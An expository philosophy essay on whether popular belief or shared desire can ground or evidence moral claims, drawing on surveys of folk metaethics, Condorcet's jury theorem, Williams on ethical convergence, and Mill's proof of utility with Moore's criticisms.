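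Two other stories varied the time or place. Of those who judged slavery, 11% said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said it was OK in the American South, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was much larger for a story about an officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes, which many participants thought was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. In the older version, almost everyone at the time thought whipping was appropriate, so this story comes closer than the others to testing popularity. The answers fit agent relativism, the view that whether the officer acted wrongly depends on the standards of his own society. They also fit the view that whipping was always wrong but that an officer who had never heard anyone object to it deserves less blame. The question "Is it OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor?" does not distinguish between these views. Participants'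 answers to most of the stories also depended on which version they read first, and Kelly and colleagues were not sure how to interpret this.

### Reactions to disagreement

Researchers can also test whether people think a claim is objective by asking them about someone who rejects it. If Anna thinks there is a fact about whether robbery is wrong, she should think anyone who disagrees with her is mistaken.

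Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, conventions and tastes. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then told them that someone else had disagreed with them about five of the statements, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. An answer scored 3 if the student called the statement true or false and the other person mistaken, 1 if the student called it an opinion and said that neither need be mistaken, and 2 if the student gave one answer of each kind. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, the experimenters asked 76 students whether each statement could have a correct answer, instead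 of whether it was true, false or an opinion. The averages, in the same order, were 2.70, 2.60, 1.97 and 1.43.

The students therefore put ethics closer to science than to etiquette. Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants ascribed objectivity to ethical statements in very similar patterns.

These averages combine answers that varied a lot from one statement to another, though. In the first experiment, 68% of the students said it was true that opening fire on a crowded street is wrong, but only 2% said a statement about the permissibility of abortion was true. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements in the same category.

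A bigger problem is that 86% called a statement about driving on the left true, more than for any of the ethical statements. The students presumably didn't think that the rule of the road would hold whatever other drivers did. They must have meant "true" in something like the weaker sense in which it is true that a banknote is worth ten pounds. The answer "surely mistaken" is no better evidence of belief in stance-independence, at least when both people belong to the same society. Ben would say the same of a neighbour who condemns the servitude.

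Goodwin and Darley also asked the students what their ethical beliefs rested on. One option was that "society could not survive without its citizens holding these beliefs". The researchers classed this as a non-objective basis and did not expect the students who chose it to be more objectivist than the others. Those students were slightly more objectivist, although in the first experiment the result was only marginally significant. They may have thought that what a society needs to survive is a matter of fact, though a defender of step 3 would say that they were confused, since a standard that a society needs is merely conventional.

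### Consensus as a clue to whether there is one answer

The students seem to have treated shooting into a crowd so differently from abortion partly because nearly everyone agrees about the first. In a later study, Goodwin and Darley asked participants about 12 moral beliefs and had them estimate what percentage of US citizens would agree with each. Across the beliefs, estimated agreement and perceived objectivity had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Goodwin and Darley's *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012) reports that perceived consensus influences perceived objectivity. The correlation alone would not show this, because someone who thinks a belief is plainly true may assume that others can see it too.

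According to PsyPost's *Even young children can distinguish different kinds of moral beliefs*, the preschoolers and adults in Heiphetz and Young (2016) thought that moral beliefs had only one right answer when they were widely shared, but not when they were controversial. However, the widely shared beliefs set a good act against a bad one, while the controversial beliefs came from dilemmas between two good acts or two bad ones. The children may have been reacting to the difficulty of the dilemmas rather than to how many people agreed.

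In *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), Ayars and Nichols argue that consensus can be evidence that a claim is universally true, rather than true only relative to a culture or a person. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question. If it has one right answer, and each person has a 90% chance of finding it, the chance of a nine-to-one split is about 39%. If it has no single right answer, and each person is as likely to say yes as no, the chance is about 2%. A nine-to-one split therefore favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about 20, while a five-to-five split favours the second by a factor of more than 160.

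People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols summarise the finding that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal if they hear that the vast majority agree about it than if they hear that a bare majority do.

The calculation assumes that people form their moral beliefs independently, which Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) question in *Simulating Metaethics*. If nine people all copied a tenth, we would learn very little from their agreement. The calculation also assumes that the second hypothesis predicts an even split, but it doesn't have to. Almost everyone prefers a dry bed to a wet one, but this is no reason to think that dry beds are better independently of what people like. Mackie pointed out that moral agreement could have the same explanation.

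### Judging common behaviour to be right

How common a behaviour is also affects how moral people think it is. In nine experiments, Björn Lindström and colleagues varied how common altruistic and selfish behaviour was in a social interaction. They report in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (2018) that people judged both kinds of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. People may have a good reason to excuse common selfishness, since it may be unfair to expect anyone to be generous among people who give nothing back. But that doesn't explain the result for altruism, where one might, if anything, expect people to judge generosity more favourably when it is rare.

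*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants. After learning how common a behaviour was, participants revised their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgements. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people strongly associate the concepts "common" and "moral" in an implicit association test, which usually measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their participants also tended to confuse the two kinds of concept when recalling what they had read.

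*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports the same link among more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, for how frequent and how justified they were. Those who thought a behaviour was more frequent also tended to find it more justified. This is a correlation, and people who cheat on their taxes have a motive to believe that cheating is both common and justified. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that the effect is stronger for what is common in a person's own group than for what is common in other groups.

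### A sign of rightness, or what makes an act right?

An experiment that only measures whether people judge an act more favourably after learning that it is common cannot show whether they think popularity makes acts right. Suppose Anna and Ben both learn that an act they had thought rare is common, and each infers that most people approve of it. Both now judge the act more favourably, Anna because she takes the approval as evidence that the act is right, and Ben because he thinks the approval makes it right.

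The size of the majority might help distinguish Ben's view from Anna's. On Ben's theory, an act is permissible whether 51% or 95% of people approve of it, whereas for Anna a larger majority is usually better evidence. Ayars and Nichols's participants distinguished between a vast majority and a bare one, which fits Anna's view better, but they were judging whether a claim was universal, not whether it was right.

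The same researchers found that people who reject universal truth still regard highly atypical positions as mistaken. This could suggest that a position is mistaken *because* hardly anyone holds it, as Ben would say. Another explanation is that popularity can be a sign of truth, even when that truth holds only relative to a place. Sytsma and colleagues imagine that 49% of people say it is summer, 49% say it is winter and 2% say it is autumn. What season it is depends on where one lives, but someone in the 2% still has good reason to change her mind.

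A more direct method is to ask people what would follow if opinion changed, as Pölzler and Wright did in a survey of 172 people. Participants were recruited partly through an online marketplace for small tasks and partly at an American college. Pölzler and Wright taught them the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, tested their understanding, and excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks or rushing. The remaining 117 chose between six accounts of morality.

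| Account | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Moral claims only express feelings or attitudes | 30% |
| An act is wrong only if most people in the culture think so | 27% |
| An act is wrong whatever anyone thinks | 20% |
| An act is wrong only if God forbids it | 12% |
| An act is wrong only if the individual thinks so | 7% |
| No act is ever right or wrong | 4% |

The second account is close to Ben's theory and explicitly includes the claim that the act would not be wrong if the majority did not think it was. Rather more people, 53%, chose "cultural inventions" when asked which metaphor best suits moral facts. The metaphor is easier to accept, perhaps because an invention can be as necessary as Hume thought property was.

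Pölzler and Wright classed 77% of the answers to their general questions as anti-realist, and 89% of the answers about ten particular moral statements. By "anti-realist" they mean denying that there are moral truths independent of what people think, so Ben counts as an anti-realist, even though he is a realist on the minimal definition. Pölzler and Wright's definition explains part of the contrast with Goodwin and Darley. Many participants said that when two people from the same culture disagreed, one was right and the other wrong, but that both could be right if they came from different cultures. If Pölzler and Wright had counted as realist all the answers that only one person was right in a same-culture disagreement, the realist share for the particular statements would have risen from 11% to 40%.

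There are reasons not to take the 89% at face value. Most of the questions had four anti-realist options and only two realist ones, and none of the statements was about murder or rape. It is also odd that none of the answers about refusing to hire someone because of their race fell under non-religious realism, compared with 10% for abortion, because Goodwin and Darley's students were far more objectivist about discrimination. The statement was that such discrimination is *not* wrong, and the negative may have confused people. The survey also didn't offer shared concern or social cohesion as a basis for morality. Someone who thinks torture is wrong because of what it does to something everyone cares about might have picked "wrong whatever anyone thinks" as the nearest option.

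Bush and Moss (2020) object more generally, in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, that most participants do not understand the questions as metaethical, or at least not as the researchers intend. A student who says that neither side need be mistaken about abortion may only mean that the issue is difficult. Participants' answers may also be influenced by how they want to come across. In one of the studies in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants gave different metaethical answers when they tried to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. In another, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them made no difference.

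### What ordinary opinion can settle

Even if better experiments showed that everyone thinks like Anna, and so treats morality as something that opinions can get right or wrong, everyone could be mistaken, much as the children in Nisan's study were probably mistaken about first names. As Pölzler puts it elsewhere, that humans experience things in a certain way does not prove they are that way. A belief in universal truth might spread because it is useful. Sytsma and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 in which universalists adopted a view once they estimated that at least 70% of people held it, while relativists kept their own view for as long as they remained relativists. Populations that began as all universalists soon became unanimous unless they started almost evenly divided. Populations that began as all relativists became unanimous only if one view had a clear lead at the start.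 Universalism benefited the simulated people when they needed to coordinate, whether or not the question had a universal answer, but in other simulations it entrenched inequalities.

Critics who argue that morality is objective because most people think so are appealing to popularity, which is the fallacy they find in popularity theories. The presumptive argument is more careful, because it treats the way morality seems only as a reason that further evidence can outweigh. But Pölzler and Wright conclude that a survey in which morality does not seem objective to most people should then count against objectivity. The realist David Brink had already denied that his argument was a prediction about "the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was interested in what moral thought and practice presuppose. If he is right, Turiel's interviews may be more relevant than the surveys, since a child who denies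 that a teacher's permission would make hair-pulling acceptable is making a moral judgment, not describing a theory of morality.

Suppose instead that everyone thinks like Ben. This would remove one reason for believing that morality is objective, but it wouldn't make Ben's theory true. His theory is that majorities determine which acts are permissible, but it doesn't follow that they determine what permissibility is. To support his theory by appealing to the agreement, he would need to treat it as evidence, as Anna does, and explain why we should expect people to be reliable about metaethics.

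The evidence therefore only partly supports the assumption that people ordinarily think moral rules have more authority than convention can give them. Many people think that a teacher or a law cannot make it acceptable to hurt someone, at least in simple cases, so a theory that reduced all moral rules to enacted ones would conflict with ordinary thinking. It is much less clear that people think hurting someone would still be wrong if everyone's opinion changed. The objection from ordinary thinking is even weaker against a theory based on shared concern. When children explain why pulling hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it, they say that it hurts, and nearly everyone cares about not being hurt.

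## Popular belief as evidence for a moral claim

Anna takes the approval of 900 townspeople as evidence that the servitude is permissible, and logic textbooks usually class arguments like hers as fallacies. In its bare form, the argument has a single premise:

- Most people believe P.
- Therefore, P is true.

A majority can be wrong, so a moral claim's popularity doesn't prove it true. Popularity could still be evidence for the claim, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without guaranteeing one. The dispute is about whether popularity gives a moral claim any support.

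Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair think it doesn't. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* they call the bare form "outrageous", as Dedrick reports in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?* (2019). They also think it is rare, and that most people who appeal to popularity rely on a second premise:

- Most people believe P.
- When most people believe something, there are usually good reasons for believing it.
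- Therefore, P is true.

Johnson and Blair accept that the second premise is sometimes reasonable. If everyone in a community believes that the fish in a nearby lake are contaminated, a newcomer has good reason to believe it too, because the locals have probably seen dead fish or know somebody who fell ill. A newcomer to Anna's town could try to reason the same way about the servitude, but it is harder to say what the 900 might have noticed that would show the servitude is permissible.

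### Whether popularity does any of the work

Douglas Walton (1998), in *Appeal to Popular Opinion*, defended some appeals to popularity that come with other premises. Jansen (2018), in *Ad populum arguments in a political context*, gives the example of arguing that global warming is happening because 95% of climate scientists think so and they are experts who base their conclusions on research. David Godden replied to Walton in 2008 that such cases don't justify the appeal to popularity, because it is the added premise about expertise that makes the argument reasonable. Jansen agrees with Godden about claims of fact.

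Godden is right that 95% agreement among the scientists would mean little if they knew nothing about the climate. But their expertise would not support the conclusion if only 5% of them accepted it. Once there is a reason to count the scientists' opinions, the number who agree matters, so it seems wrong to say that only the premise about expertise supports the conclusion.

Calling a belief common knowledge doesn't avoid Godden's criticism. Herman and Oswald (2021), in *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments*, quote his conclusion that appeals to common knowledge "provide no better evidence" than appeals to popular opinion. They add that speakers who say "everybody knows" rarely mean everybody, and that the phrase can spare them from giving evidence. If Anna said everybody knows the servitude is permissible, she would be ignoring the 100.

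### Majority opinion in collective decisions

Appeals to popularity seem more respectable when the question is what a group should do. Suppose most of a town wants to move the market to Saturday, and a councillor argues that the council should therefore move it. Johnson and Blair distinguish between using majority opinion as a procedure, where people have agreed to settle something by a vote, and using it as a criterion of whether a view is true or plausible. They consider only the second use fallacious. People can accept the authority of a vote and still think the majority was wrong, as Socrates did when he stayed in prison.

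Jansen objects that this leaves out what the councillor is probably doing, which is treating what so many people want as relevant to a collective decision. Nobody has voted yet, so she isn't reporting the result of a procedure, and she need not think that public opinion makes Saturday the correct day. Jansen considers this kind of argument weak, because polls can mislead, opinions change quickly, majorities can mistreat minorities, and politicians often create the opinions they cite. In July 2016, for example, President Erdoğan of Turkey said that his people wanted the death penalty, after starting the discussion himself. But a weak argument can still add some support alongside other reasons, so Jansen doesn't think this kind is necessarily fallacious.

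Anna can't use the councillor's defence. A market exists to suit the people who use it, so their wishes are part of what makes Saturday a good day. But on Anna's own view, the townspeople's wishes don't help make servitude permissible. She could argue that the council should consider the wishes of the 900 when it decides what to do, but that is a different conclusion, and the council would have to consider the wishes of the 100 as well.

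Jansen also doubts that anyone in real debates uses majority opinion as a criterion of correctness, and found no example in a set of speeches by the Dutch politician Geert Wilders. But politicians' speeches may not be the best place to look, since more than a quarter of the people in Pölzler and Wright's survey chose an account close to Ben's. "Criterion" is also ambiguous, since it could mean evidence that a claim is correct, which is how Anna uses popularity, or what makes the claim correct, which is how Ben uses it.

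### Condorcet's jury theorem

Dedrick defends the bare form with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet made two assumptions about the voters:

- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

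If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1 (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

Suppose three judges each have an independent two-in-three chance of being right. The probability that all three are right is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 12/27, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 20/27, or about 0.74, compared with 0.67 for a single judge.

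The effect is much larger with 101 judges. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are right. If each is right with probability 0.6, the average number of correct votes is about 61, and the number seldom falls to 50 or below. But if each is right with probability 0.4, the average is about 40, and the majority is nearly always wrong.

| Group | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
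| One judge, right with probability 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 101 independent judges, each right with probability 0.6 | 0.979 |
| 101 independent judges, each right with probability 0.4 | 0.021 |
| 101 judges who copy three leaders, each leader right with probability 0.6 | 0.648 |

In the last row, three of the 101 judges make up their own minds, and the other 98 split about equally among those three and copy their votes. Any two of the three who agree then control a majority, so the group does only as well as three judges would. If more than half of the judges copied the same person, the group would do no better than that person.

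Even occasional copying can make majority opinion less reliable. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a model in which each voter follows a single opinion leader with probability *q* and otherwise judges independently, with probability *p* of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, and a very large group can outvote the leader only if this is more than one half. If *p* is 0.6, *q* must be below one sixth. If voters follow the leader more often than that, the majority of a very large group is right about as often as the leader is.

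Dedrick rejects the inference from "the best-selling minivan" to "the best minivan" partly because the theorem is restricted to two options, while buyers choose among many models. But Christian List and Robert Goodin have extended the theorem to more than two options. In their version, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The minivan inference might still fail because buyers also care about price. Dedrick also thinks that "square dancing is good" is not a choice between two options, because "good" suggests a comparison with other things. This would limit the defence for many value judgements, but "the servitude is permissible" doesn't seem comparative in this way.

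The theorem doesn't show that people are competent. Dedrick proposes that we assume they are, as a group, unless the nature of the claim suggests otherwise. In a survey of 26,492 people in 24 countries, 61% said they believed in intelligent alien civilisations. Dedrick gives this majority no weight, because there is too little evidence for anyone to be competent on the question.

Godden could reply that Dedrick has not defended the bare form, because competence and independence are additional premises. But an inference from a thermometer reading also depends on the thermometer working, and people seldom state that premise. The disagreement is about what we may take for granted. We trust thermometers because people have checked them against other thermometers and against illness. Nobody has checked the public's moral opinions in a comparable way, so Dedrick's default needs more defence for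 moral claims than for claims about contaminated fish.

### Whether moral opinion meets the conditions

For long periods, majorities of free people in many societies accepted slavery. If slavery was wrong, most of them were mistaken, so the average person's probability of being right about it was below one half. In such a case, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong, as the third row of the table shows.

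A defender of popular opinion can point out that the same people were right about many other things, such as the wrongness of murdering a neighbour. One terrible error doesn't prove that people are usually wrong about morality. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point about juries. Jurors may be right in most cases but usually wrong in cases where, for example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Anna therefore needs to ask whether the servitude is more like the murder of a neighbour or more like slavery. It is clearly more like slavery, because the masters profit from it, grew up with it, and have a strong incentive not to listen to the people it harms.

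Majority opinion would be better evidence if it went against the majority's interests. Suppose again that the harvest depends on the servitude, and 900 people come to disapprove of it anyway. Self-interest can't explain their disapproval, so it is more likely that they have noticed that the servitude is wrong. A 900 to 100 vote against it would therefore give Anna better evidence than the same vote in favour.

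Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a general argument that people could not be systematically worse than chance, because anyone who discovered that they were usually wrong could do better by reversing their judgements. A weather forecaster might manage this, since they find out the next day whether it rained. But slaveholders received no such correction, and those who heard their critics could dismiss them.

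The example of slavery assumes that slavery really was wrong. Ben would deny that it was wrong in a society whose majority approved of it, so the example is not a neutral test of his theory. Anna's critics can use it against her, but they shouldn't base their own certainty on the fact that nearly everyone now condemns slavery, because they would then be appealing to one majority's opinion against another's. They can appeal instead to what slavery did to people and to the weakness of its defenders' arguments.

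The independence condition is also hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, a language and ways of thinking. For moral beliefs, a similar upbringing is probably the most important common cause. Two masters who have never met may both approve of servitude because their parents taught them the same things.

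We could try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Given that everyone had this upbringing, we may learn nothing more from one master's opinion about how likely another is to be right. But if the upbringing was misleading, each of them is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. They prove a more modest theorem that requires only that people are competent more often than they are incompetent. Under that theorem, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but they don't become infallible.

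For example, suppose people's upbringing helps them with three quarters of moral questions, which each person gets right with probability 0.7, and misleads them about the other quarter, which each person gets right with probability 0.3. A single person is then right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 people is almost always right about the first three quarters and almost always wrong about the rest, so it is right about 75% of the time. A majority of a million people would do no better. If the 101 people's errors were independent, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

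Anna faces another problem because she already knows that the vote went 900 to 100. If each person were independently right with probability 0.6, each approving vote would multiply the odds that the servitude is permissible by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each disapproving vote would divide them by 1.5. The 800 extra approving votes would therefore multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 800, a number with 141 digits. A poll can't justify that much confidence. The assumption also implies a split of about 600 to 400, so a split of 900 to 100 is strong evidence that it is false.

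We would expect 900 approving votes if the servitude is permissible and the townspeople are each right 90% of the time, but also if it is wrong and they are each mistaken 90% of the time. Anna can't tell from the split alone which of these is true. She needs some other reason to think that people in her town are good judges of servitude.

### What explains moral agreement

Another way to defend appeals to popularity is to ask why people agree. *Informal Fallacies as Inferences to the Best Explanation* (2006) suggests that most such appeals are reasonable. The locals' belief about the lake is evidence because the best explanation for it is that the fish are contaminated. If they would have believed the same thing about clean fish, their belief would give a newcomer no evidence of contamination.

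Some moral realists use this kind of reasoning on a larger scale. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses Michael Smith's argument that moral debate has tended to produce agreement and that the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths. Michael Huemer makes a similar argument from the worldwide decline of slavery, torture and other practices. He writes, "Why was slavery abolished? Because slavery was unjust."

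In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams had already questioned such explanations. He thought that when scientists come to agree, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. He accepted that people might one day agree about ethics too, but he thought this explanation would be wrong for agreement about general ethical questions. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how much people disagree.

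Williams compared ethics with colour vision. An explanation of how we see colours also shows that colour vision reliably helps us find our way around the physical world, so it gives us no reason to distrust what we see. A social scientist could explain how people in Anna's town learn who may give orders to whom. That explanation would show that their beliefs help them get by in the town, but not that the town is a good one. Williams also thought that ethics lacks a credible theory of error, meaning an account of why people on one side of a disagreement go wrong. He thought conflicts between ethical outlooks have "too many credible explanations of other kinds".

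He accepted that people can have some ethical knowledge. People who share a concept such as brutality or treachery can know that it applies to a particular act, and their agreement may depend on what the act was like. He had doubts about more general judgements, such as whether a way of life is right. He thought the idea that these could be objective made sense only if we could show which social world is best for human beings, given their needs and motivations. He didn't expect anyone to succeed in showing this, though some naturalists attempt something close to it.

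Hassan describes several ways people might come to agree without discovering a moral truth. A speaker may win them over by rhetoric or good looks, or they may be afraid to stand out. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements converged once they had to describe what they saw to a group. Rulers can also impose a moral outlook on a people and deprive dissenters of the means to maintain their own. Hassan doesn't claim that such causes explain the whole history of moral agreement, but he argues that Smith and Huemer need historical evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons.

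Agreement among many societies may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because societies copy and coerce one another as individuals do. The American Revolution influenced the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. If a hundred countries adopt an ideal from three, their agreement is not much better evidence than the agreement of the three.

Williams's contrast is open to challenge, too. He thought science could converge on a description of the world as it is independently of any human perspective. Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, points out that nobody can define "supply" and "demand" in the language of physics, yet there are laws about them. Economists could presumably come to accept such a law because it holds. So moral facts might still explain why people agree, even if they have no place in physics.

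Huemer's explanation of abolition might be correct if slavery was unjust because of what it did to enslaved people. That treatment made them run away, revolt and tell others about their lives, so the facts that made slavery unjust would also have helped to end it. An opponent could accept this history and still deny that calling the treatment unjust adds anything to the explanation. But the history gives some reason to take the later condemnation of slavery more seriously than the earlier acceptance of it, since the suffering of enslaved people helped to cause the condemnation.

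The 900 can't give a comparable account of their approval. Their upbringing and their interest in cheap labour would lead them to approve of the servitude even if it were wrong, so their approval is very poor evidence that the servitude is permissible.

### Whom the charge of fallacy reaches

The charge therefore applies to Anna if she infers just from a poll that the servitude is permissible. Godden would say that popularity alone can't support her conclusion, and Dedrick could say that the masters are neither competent nor independent judges of servitude. Dedrick wants to drop the label "fallacy of popularity" because it can hide the real faults in an argument. Dedrick has a point, since a critic who only says "*ad populum*" has not shown that the masters are unreliable, and would have no answer for someone who cited a majority with a good record and no stake in the matter.

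None of this counts against Ben's theory, which grounds moral standards in the masters' approval. As long as the masters really do approve, their competence and independence don't matter to his theory, so a critic needs a different objection.

Ben can't support his theory with Condorcet's theorem or the wisdom of crowds, because both presuppose that one option is correct independently of how people vote, which his theory denies. The theorem gives the probability that a majority will find the correct option, whereas on Ben's theory the majority is always right, however its members made up their minds. Suppose three people are the entire population of a village, and each decides by tossing a coin whether to approve of an act. Each agrees with the majority, and so is "right", with probability 0.75, and the majority is right every time, even though nobody in the village has any insight into the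 matter.

The theorem could still help Ben find out what most of the town approves of. He could ask a large number of people what they think their neighbours approve of. That question has a factual answer, so if the people were competent and independent enough, the majority would probably be right. But their answer would give Ben no reason to think that the town's approval makes anything permissible.

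## Mill's argument from what everyone desires

People can all care about something without having any opinion about morality. Everyone in the town of 1,000 wants to be free, including people who have never considered whether freedom is good. The best-known attempt to support a moral theory with a fact of this kind is in chapter 4 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, says that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Mill tried to support the theory's underlying claim about value, that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, meaning for its own sake.

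Mill didn't think anyone could prove this in the ordinary way. We usually show that something is good by showing that it leads to something else we already accept as good. Medicine, for example, is good because it leads to health. These explanations have to stop somewhere, and Mill asked how we can support the claim that the last thing in the chain is good. His answer has three steps.

1. People desire their own happiness as an end, so happiness is desirable as an end.
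2. Each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
3. People desire nothing except happiness as an end, so nothing else is desirable as an end.

### From "desired" to "desirable"

Mill supported the first step by comparing "desirable" with "visible". He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the sole evidence that something is desirable "is that people do actually desire it". G. E. Moore found the mistake so obvious that he wondered how Mill had missed it. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he pointed out that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. Seeing a thing proves that it can be seen, but people can want things that aren't worth wanting. Moore noted that Mill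 himself called some objects of desire better and nobler than others.

Dale Miller points out in *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* that Mill's wording changes from "proof" to "evidence" partway through the comparison. Miller adds that everyone's desire for happiness might be evidence, though not proof, since it may be hard to believe that every human being wants the wrong thing. However, natural selection would presumably have made humans want pleasure whether or not pleasure was good, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement among people who share an upbringing.

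Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, defends the first step without relying on how many people agree. He thinks Mill's comparison works like an inference about colour. If a tomato looks red to Anna, she has evidence that it is red, although the lighting might be deceiving her. Similarly, he takes Mill to think that desiring something is a way of seeing it as good. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the reasoning:

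- If we desire something, it appears good to us.
- The way things appear is normally evidence of how they are, though not conclusive evidence.
- So if we desire something, we have evidence that it is good.

Orsi finds the first premise in Mill's claim that to desire a thing is to find it pleasant, and that to think of it as pleasant is to think of it as desirable. But Mill also described people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, and falling presumably doesn't appear good to them. Orsi replies that Mill never called this impulse a desire. Orsi also admits that the argument doesn't show that desire is the only evidence of value. Even if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might be other evidence that it was bad.

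This reading answers Moore's objection, but it makes Mill's argument much less useful to someone who wants to ground moral standards in shared concern. Anna's seeing a tomato as red doesn't make it red. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, likewise treats desire as a faculty that detects value and is sometimes wrong, and he quotes Henry West's remark that desire "does not confer desirability". If Boone and West are right, Mill uses everyone's desire for happiness as Anna uses the approval of the 900, as a sign of something that doesn't depend on it.

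Other philosophers give desire a larger role. Mawson (2002), in *Mill's Proof*, assumes that for Mill, facts about what people actually desire *make* an ultimate end worth pursuing. He is more interested in finding a good argument than in Mill's own opinions, and he admits that the Mill he describes may have little in common with the historical one. A critic who cites Mill as grounding value in human desires therefore has to show that Mill held this view.

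### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how. "All 1,000 people want to be free" doesn't logically imply "the masters ought to free the servants". The inference becomes valid if we add the premise that people ought to have whatever everyone wants for themselves. But this premise is a moral claim, and we couldn't establish it just by finding out what people want.

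Mill can hardly have overlooked the gap, since he wrote in his *System of Logic* that claims about what ought to be differ in kind from claims about what is. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill respected it by starting from something evaluative. On this reading, Mill's evidence is what a desire presents to us, that something is good, rather than the psychological fact that we have the desire.

Mawson's solution is instead to treat "ought" sentences as disguised commands, which are neither true nor false. Mill's proof then shows only that it is reasonable to follow the principle of utility, because each person's ultimate end is their own happiness and promoting everyone's happiness is the best way to achieve it. It is hard to believe that a master who lives comfortably off his servants' work would best achieve his own happiness by promoting everyone's. Macleod (2013), in *Was Mill a Noncognitivist?*,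 also argues that there is no firm textual evidence that Mill thought "ought" claims state no facts.

The gap between descriptions of people's wants and moral conclusions is a problem for inferring one from the other, but it doesn't rule out the view that shared concern grounds moral standards. "There is water in this glass" doesn't logically imply "there is H₂O in this glass" without the further premise that water is H₂O, but that premise is true. A theorist could likewise admit that no description of people's wants logically implies a moral conclusion and still hold that their wants make the conclusion true, though she would need to give a reason to believe this.

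### Moore's open question

Mill could close the gap by defining "good" in terms of desire, but Moore thought this would make the argument empty. If "we ought to desire happiness" just means "we do desire happiness", Mill has told us only that we desire happiness because we desire it.

Moore's open-question argument is a more general objection to such definitions. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he applied it to the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". This definition is more plausible than "what we desire", because it allows for a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. But we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. If the definition were correct, Moore said, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. He accepted that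 whatever we desire to desire might always be good, but argued that because we understand what it would mean to doubt this, we must have two different notions in mind.

This was part of an argument by elimination (Shackel 2021). Moore thought that "good" had to be complex, meaningless or simple, and he ruled out the first two. The same test applies to other moral words (*Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We can grant that everyone in the town cares about freedom and still ask whether anyone ought to protect it.

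A more careful definition doesn't obviously help. In his *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered what a person would desire if they could perfectly forecast, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like. This excludes desires based on a mistake about the thing itself, but Sidgwick noted that choosing it could still be bad on the whole because of what comes with it. For example, having a servant could be bad on the whole even if the master foresaw perfectly how pleasant it would be.

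Naturalists usually reply that two concepts can refer to one property. People could once sensibly doubt that water was H₂O because the concepts differ, even though water and H₂O are the same substance. Similarly, "good" and "what everyone cares about" may differ in meaning even if being good and being what everyone cares about are the same property. Moore's argument would then count against a claim about the meaning of "good", but not against one about the nature of goodness.

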